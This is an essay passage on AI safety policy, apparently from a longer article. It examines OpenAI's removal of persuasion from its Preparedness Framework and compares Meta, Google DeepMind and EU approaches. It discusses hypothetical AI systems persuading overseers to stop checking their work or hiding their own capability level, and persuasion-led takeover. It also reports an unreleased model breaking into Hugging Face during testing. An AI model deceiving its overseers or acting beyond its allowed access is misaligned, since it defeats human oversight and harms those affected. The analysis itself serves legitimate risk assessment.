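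Parts of the old persuasion category remain in the framework. OpenAI created "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. One of these, long-range autonomy, includes social engineering when an attack requires it, such as tricking an engineer into revealing a password. Another covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee them. Persuasion on its own is neither a tracked nor a research category.

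Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories, while some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. The most detailed objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

### Was irreversibility the deciding criterion?

The only technical reason Mowshowitz could find in the rules for leaving persuasion out was that its harms are not "instantaneous or irremediable". He summed up OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible". If he is right, the company acted on a version of premise 1.

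That is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. It is supported by the fact that the criterion was new in 2025 and OpenAI had tracked persuasion without it. But OpenAI's sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. Measurability may also have influenced the decision, as no test comes close to measuring whether an AI could take over a government. OpenAI may have thought persuasion failed several criteria.

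Mowshowitz saw some merit in the criterion. When he asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess it, the answer was that it looked "engineered rather than principled", which he considered partly unfair. He wrote that if people can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, that is a good reason to leave the harm out of the framework.

He objected that people might fail to deal with persuasion because they "would be persuaded not to". He thought this could begin well below the Critical level. An AI at the Critical level could also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not at that level. He therefore rejected leaving society to respond, since society could hardly cope with such an AI even if it knew about it and tried to prepare.

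OpenAI could address the objection without changing the text of its criterion, by reading the word "feasible" strictly. An election is a feasible remedy if voters only need to be legally and physically able to remove the AI's allies. But if a feasible remedy must be one that people would actually use, an election that the AI's allies are almost certain to win doesn't qualify, so some persuasion-led takeovers would count as irremediable. The severity criterion would still be a problem.

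Mowshowitz also argued that a company needs to measure a risk long before it becomes serious, and worried that the new approach would delay work on persuasion until too late. The 2023 framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz described the new method as revising the framework once such a risk becomes known. This plan is especially risky for persuasion, because the AI might be persuading the people who would have to notice the risk.

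### Where the criterion came from

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) considered only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI kept the wording of the last criterion almost unchanged, replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", and added that the risk must be measurable.

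Meta wanted practical criteria that would let it base decisions on evidence. It concentrated on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons rather than on many theoretical risks. This is reasonable for a company that has to test every major model, but it favours dangers that are easy to describe and simulate.

Because of the word "or", a harm can meet the criterion by being either immediate or infeasible to reverse. A cyber attack that blacks out a region qualifies even if engineers can restore power within a week, since people feel the effects at once. A slow loss of political control qualifies only if nobody can feasibly reverse it. A quick, temporary harm can therefore qualify when a slow, probably permanent one doesn't. This makes sense as a way to account for warning time, since nobody can prepare for a blackout after it has begun, but much less sense as a measure of how much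 value a catastrophe destroys.

OpenAI did allow for slow harms elsewhere. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category partly because it saw a "potentially irremediable risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate in ways people find hard to follow. Self-improvement wouldn't kill anyone directly, but oversight could fall behind and people might lose control of the AI, which could then lead to severe harm. The same argument could apply to an AI that persuades its overseers to stop checking its work. OpenAI did not explain why a potentially irremediable risk was enough reason to track self-improvement but not persuasion, though it may have thought self-improvement was easier to measure.

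### Meta's later approach

The 2026 successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, kept the criterion. Meta wrote that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that these remain serious but belong to its other safety processes. A gradual persuasion-led takeover that people might still reverse fits this description closely.

The same document covers persuasion that causes enough deaths or financial loss. One catastrophic outcome Meta lists is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from automated fraud, extortion and scams, including schemes in which AI grooms its victims over time. An AI that persuaded millions of people to hand over their savings could qualify, but one that persuaded them to give up political power might not, since it could do so without causing any financial loss.

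Meta also added loss of control, meaning that people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have major effects on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that power. It looks for failures in two means of control, evaluating an AI before deployment and monitoring it in operation. It didn't try to list all the disasters that might follow, because many of them, and their timing, may be impossible to foresee. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI stopped performing as intended.

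This approach suits persuasion better than waiting until harm can be counted. Monitoring can fail because an AI disables the monitor or because the people who read the alerts trust the AI's explanation of them. A developer could test for the second failure, for example by having a model try to talk trained reviewers out of reporting a violation. This would measure whether people remain willing to correct an AI, which matters more for recovery than whether they change their minds about a tax.

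### Google DeepMind and the EU

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it updated again in April 2026. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. It depends on how strongly a model can influence people and how much harm would result, regardless of whether anyone could later undo that harm.

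Google DeepMind's threshold only partly addresses a persuasion-led takeover, because it mainly covers people misusing a model. But a test of whether a model can manipulate people on request also shows what the model might be able to do for its own purposes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that companies must always assess if they sign its safety chapter:

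- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code's description of manipulation covers AI that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it fits both an AI that wins elections and one that needs to persuade only a few ministers. It also mentions influence across several exchanges, which experiments on a single conversation can miss.

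The Code also lists difficulty of reversal as one of several characteristics that can make a risk systemic. Others include how fast the risk unfolds, whether it sets off further harms, and whether a few people or events could trigger it. A risk doesn't need all of them. Because manipulation is already on the Code's list of four systemic risks, a company can't omit it by arguing that its effects are reversible.

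OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation for models it offers in the EU, even though its own framework doesn't track that risk. Meta declined to sign. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

### A condition or a weight

OpenAI and Meta made reversibility part of an entry condition: a risk that is neither immediate nor irremediable is left out, however bad it is in other respects. The Code makes it one weight among several. A simplified example shows why the difference matters. (The numbers are illustrative.)

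Suppose that a persuasion-led takeover has a 10% probability and would cause a loss of 100 unless people recovered from it, which they would do 80% of the time. Its expected loss is 10% × 20% × 100 = 2. A second risk has a 1% probability and would cause the same loss with no chance of recovery, so its expected loss is 1. If the company tracks only irreversible risks, it tracks the second and ignores the first, although the first has twice the expected loss. Using reversibility as a weight already reduces persuasion's expected loss from 10 to 2, and there is no reason to then count it as zero.

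An entry condition also makes small disagreements matter too much. If a company excluded every risk with a recovery probability above 50%, it would include a takeover with a 49% chance of recovery but not one with a 51% chance, even though their expected losses would be nearly the same, at 5.1 and 4.9. Nobody can estimate a recovery probability to within twenty percentage points, let alone the two that separate these cases.

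Companies still have good reasons to use conditions. Some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to pause a training run. Clear conditions also make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company kept its promises, whereas a company can adjust weights until it gets a convenient answer. But a company could apply a condition to the overall expected harm, with reversibility as one input, rather than to reversibility alone.

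It could also use more than two levels of attention. OpenAI's research categories already provide another level, in which the company commits to developing threat models and tests for risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. Persuasion seems a natural candidate because it lacks both measurement and threat models. When Mowshowitz asked o3 about the removal, he got a recommendation to do at least this much.

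Leaving persuasion out altogether has another drawback, because testing is one way to find out whether the assumption of reversibility is true. A company that measured how long its models' influence lasts, or how often people reject a correction, could revise its view. OpenAI may still run such studies, but its current framework has no persuasion threshold that would require the company to act on the results.

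### OpenAI's planned rewrite

Tracking a category can lead a developer to pause work on a model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The rewrite was also a response to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

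Both events concerned cyber attacks, so they are not direct evidence that OpenAI will reconsider persuasion. But the break-in weakens the case for relying on a company to notice when an ability it doesn't track becomes dangerous, because OpenAI misjudged a model even in an area it was tracking.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, still citing the framework announced in April 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework since. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them internally, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Some of these safeguards might catch a model that was manipulating people. But under the 2025 framework, evidence that a model could convince almost anyone to act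 against their own interests would not by itself require OpenAI to stop developing it. In 2023, OpenAI would have had to stop if safeguards couldn't reduce the risk.
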